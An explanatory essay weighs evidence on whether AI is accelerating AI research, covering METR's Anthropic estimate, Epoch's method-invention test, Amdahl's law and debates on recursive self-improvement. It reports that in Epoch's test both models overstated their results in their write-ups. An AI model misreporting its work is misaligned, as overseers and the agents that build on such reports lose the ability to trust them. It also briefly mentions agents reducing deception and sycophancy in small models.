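Some AI research is as easy to check as a proof. Lambert's examples are training speed and the cost of each answer. Patel suggests broader measures in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The table lists these measures and the one Khatri and colleagues used for reward training, with a weakness of each.

| Research task | Possible score | What the score can miss |
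| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster training software | Tokens processed per second on each chip | Small errors that make the model worse |
| Cheaper answers | Cost per answer at the same accuracy | Losses on tasks outside the test |
| Better pre-training data or model design | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | Whether a gain in a small model survives in a large one |
| A better reward-training recipe | Success on problems kept out of training | Whether the ceiling rose or the model only reached it sooner |
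| A way to learn on the job | How fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game | Whether it could learn from a client's vague complaints |

In a reply to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu objected that choosing the score is the hard part. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy ideas into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. One is the error in predicting unseen text, which pre-training is designed to reduce. For other abilities, researchers could time a model on a new video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 works out general relativity. None of these tests requires a particular method of learning.

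The video game is the closest of these to learning on the job, and experience with a similar test supports Wu. GPT-6 Astra has a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel still can't get GPT-6 to edit his videos. Longer commercial games might be a better test, but a developer could again raise the score without producing a model that would make a good employee. Passing the general relativity test would show something important, but if every early attempt scores zero, researchers can't use the score to decide which change to try next.

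Patel also argues that a good learning algorithm improves results on many tests at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for general text and images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful in many other fields. These examples show that a method developed to raise a narrow score can work more broadly. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember the methods that spread and forget the many that improved only one test.

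The transformer may also show that an important invention can come from combining known parts. Before a 2017 paper introduced it, many researchers already knew that attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text, made training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel argues that AIs are well suited to finding such combinations because they are persistent and know the ideas of many neighbouring fields. But the right parts are much easier to identify in hindsight, and a research team in 2015 would have had thousands of other combinations to test.

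Data is another possible obstacle, since AI companies pay experts in many fields to create it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public pre-training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. That work requires expertise in machine learning but not in law or medicine, so AI researchers, human or artificial, could do it themselves. However, the study covers only pre-training, and reward training on professional work still depends on people who can say what a good contract or diagnosis looks like.

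### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

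METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

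These figures imply a smaller effect from AI than the headline suggests. If the earlier rate was 1, the current rate is 1.9. AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI the rate would be about 1.18, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6.

AI's effect on research effort must be larger than its effect on progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. If, for illustration, progress rose with the square root of research effort, AI would have to multiply effort by 2.6 to speed up progress 1.6 times, and by 4 to double it.

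Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. To explain this difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

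Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to sustain. The finding surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

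Readers can't check the whole case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to accelerate. Even so, METR's access to private data makes its estimate more credible than the company's own figures.

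AI companies' use of AI in their own research has risen rapidly. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Companies probably hand over the work that is easiest to check first, so the rest of Anthropic's research and development may be harder to automate. Researchers could also spend seven times as much on agents without making seven times as many discoveries.

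Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It supports Patel's premise that AI can speed up research when the results can be scored, and it suggests that the speedup is already large. But Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks without getting any closer to learning a job from experience.

### Asking agents to invent a method

Controlled experiments can test more directly what AI agents can discover as researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents had to reduce ten failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. Each failure was measurable, so the agents could see whether a change had helped. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

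The agents clearly succeeded at useful research. Part of their advantage may come from persistence, since testing and revising many ideas should work better than relying on a good first idea. Patel expects AIs to have this same advantage. But the agents started with a list of failures, and the harder part of safety research may be finding the ones that nobody has yet learned to measure.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to the invention that sceptics think is missing. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, so they couldn't recall it. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Epoch compared the improvement from their methods with that from the human one.

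GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40% to 60%, the models' methods would have raised it to 43% and 40.4%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This would be a serious problem in an automated laboratory, where thousands of agents would build on each other's reports.

Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in making an idea work once it has been found.

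The comparison is harsh on AI because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, while most people who try to improve training find nothing as good. A fairer test would give the same problem and budget to a sample of human researchers. The two models that worked without knowledge of the answer are also older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The test covered only one method, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often AI would succeed at other inventions.

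In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published, then asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both results. The judges may have favoured their own approach, and two projects are very few. Still, their judgement fits Lambert's view that AI is getting much better at engineering without improving as much at research.

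The failure in Epoch's test is a problem for Patel's comparison with mathematics, because researchers can check a better training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. The difference may be the cost of each try. An agent working on a proof can discard a bad step by thinking about it, but an agent improving a training method often has to train a model. At $100 per experiment, a $5,000 budget buys 50 tries, and experiments become more expensive as models get larger. In the terms used earlier, AI research is checkable but not always very repeatable.

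A laboratory can spend far more than Epoch did and may also train its agents to get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* shows some sign of this. Its best models needed less computing than human experts, though the models used only components from the published literature.

### Why faster research might not run away

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI that helps build better AI. METR (2026) warned in July that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to faster improvement, which already exists, while others mean feedback strong enough to produce a much more dramatic acceleration. Patel's forecast requires something close to the stronger kind.

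In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence would not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected the weakest abilities to hold back the rest. Each new model amazes people for about a month, until they notice where its judgement is poor or it fails to check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the researcher still has to do everything the model does badly.

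A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how strong this effect can be. If AI does a share f of the work, and does it s times as fast as a person, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

| Share of the work AI does, at 100 times human speed | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

When AI does 90% of the work, making it infinitely fast would only raise the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 10. Automating half of the remaining work would nearly double the speed-up. The few tasks that models can't do therefore matter more than all the tasks they can. Waiting for an experiment to finish counts as one of those few tasks, even if no person is involved. The same arithmetic gives Patel a reason to expect a sudden change, since most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last few per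 cent of the work.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a world in which AI becomes extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between simulation and reality persists. For this to happen, models would also have to fail at learning how to learn, and continual learning would have to remain unsolved. Millidge considers this unlikely because reward training already carries over to some extent in practice.

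Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, thinks the answer depends on how far transformers with reward training are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the best learner is very different from today's models, a million copies of an AI even slightly better than every human researcher might only perfect a design that can't match it. People often assume instead that so many copies would overcome any remaining obstacle.

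Ramez Naam's objection is about diminishing returns. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to further improvement would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified model, a 10-point improvement leads to r times as much further improvement, which leads to r times as much again, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − r) points when r is below 1. If self-sustaining feedback means r = 1, Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a total between 11.1 and 12.5 points. At r = 0.9 the total would be 100 points, and at r = 1 the improvements would never die out.

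Naam argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, which METR's later estimate contradicts. But METR's figure doesn't show whether the feedback is strong enough. Anthropic could double its pace once by giving every researcher a team of agents, then find that the next generation of agents adds much less because the remaining ideas are harder. Measurements over several more years, or a few more generations of models, would be better evidence. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that new data could change the estimate.

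Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect how quickly AI changes the world to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They mainly object to forecasts about society, so they could be right about the economy even if Patel is right about the models. But slow adoption would also slow the models' progress if they need experience from real workplaces to learn, because a company that takes a year to adopt an agent also delays its feedback by a year.

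People who follow the same evidence still disagree about the odds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the economist and AI forecaster Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam.

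### Cheaper methods or a new kind of learning

The evidence is strongest that AI can make existing methods cheaper and faster. Lambert, writing a month before Patel's essay, expects models to surpass people at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. Lambert also thinks AI could automate pre-training research within two to three years, at least the choice of data and design for the current kind of model. Companies have already cut the cost of serving some models by 10% to 30% after launch, and agents can keep looking for similar savings. Lambert does not expect any of this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

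Faster improvement in methods would still weaken the argument that reward training will become too expensive. The earlier estimate assumed that better methods cut the cost of training to a third each year and that chip capacity grew 2.5 times a year, so a 10,000-fold increase in reward training took 4.6 years. If AI doubled the pace of improvement in methods, the cost would fall to a ninth each year, and the same increase would take about three years. METR measured capabilities, not savings, so this only illustrates how much a doubled pace could matter.

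Automation could also let developers train on many more kinds of work without a new method. invertedpassion expects agents to speed up every stage of building a training environment, including the interview with the expert whose work the environment imitates. But invertedpassion expects even the resulting superintelligence to be very strong in some areas and weak in others.

There is much less evidence that AI can invent a new kind of learning. The agents at Anthropic improved scores that people had chosen, and the models in Epoch's test fell far short of one recent human invention. That invention was probably a smaller step than finding a general way to learn from a few weeks on the job. The mathematical proofs are impressive discoveries, but they answered questions people had already asked.

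How much this matters depends on how new the missing method has to be. Self-distillation already lets a model keep some of what it learned in a session, and researchers can score how much it retains and what it forgets. If this approach only needs better engineering and a few thousand experiments, improving it is a well-scoped problem of the kind Patel describes. If Byrnes is right that the foundation has to change, agents would have to look beyond variations on the models they are made from. Byrnes expects that language models will always be worse than people at that kind of research.

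Even a completely new method might not take long to find. The leading laboratories have had little reason to search hard for one while larger training runs keep producing better models. If progress stalled, they could move thousands of researchers and much of their computing power to the search, which is more than the people who have worked on the problem for decades ever had. But Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton are already looking, some of them with a great deal of money, and more effort doesn't guarantee that anyone will have the right idea. Byrnes guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years, a range that includes both a quick search and a slow one.

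AI could shorten this search without making the discovery itself. Lambert expects good ideas to become more valuable than skilled programming as coding agents take over testing them. A researcher with an unusual theory of learning used to need a team of engineers to test it on a large model. If agents can build the experiment in a few days, researchers will be able to test more of these theories properly, though each test will still need time on the same limited supply of chips.
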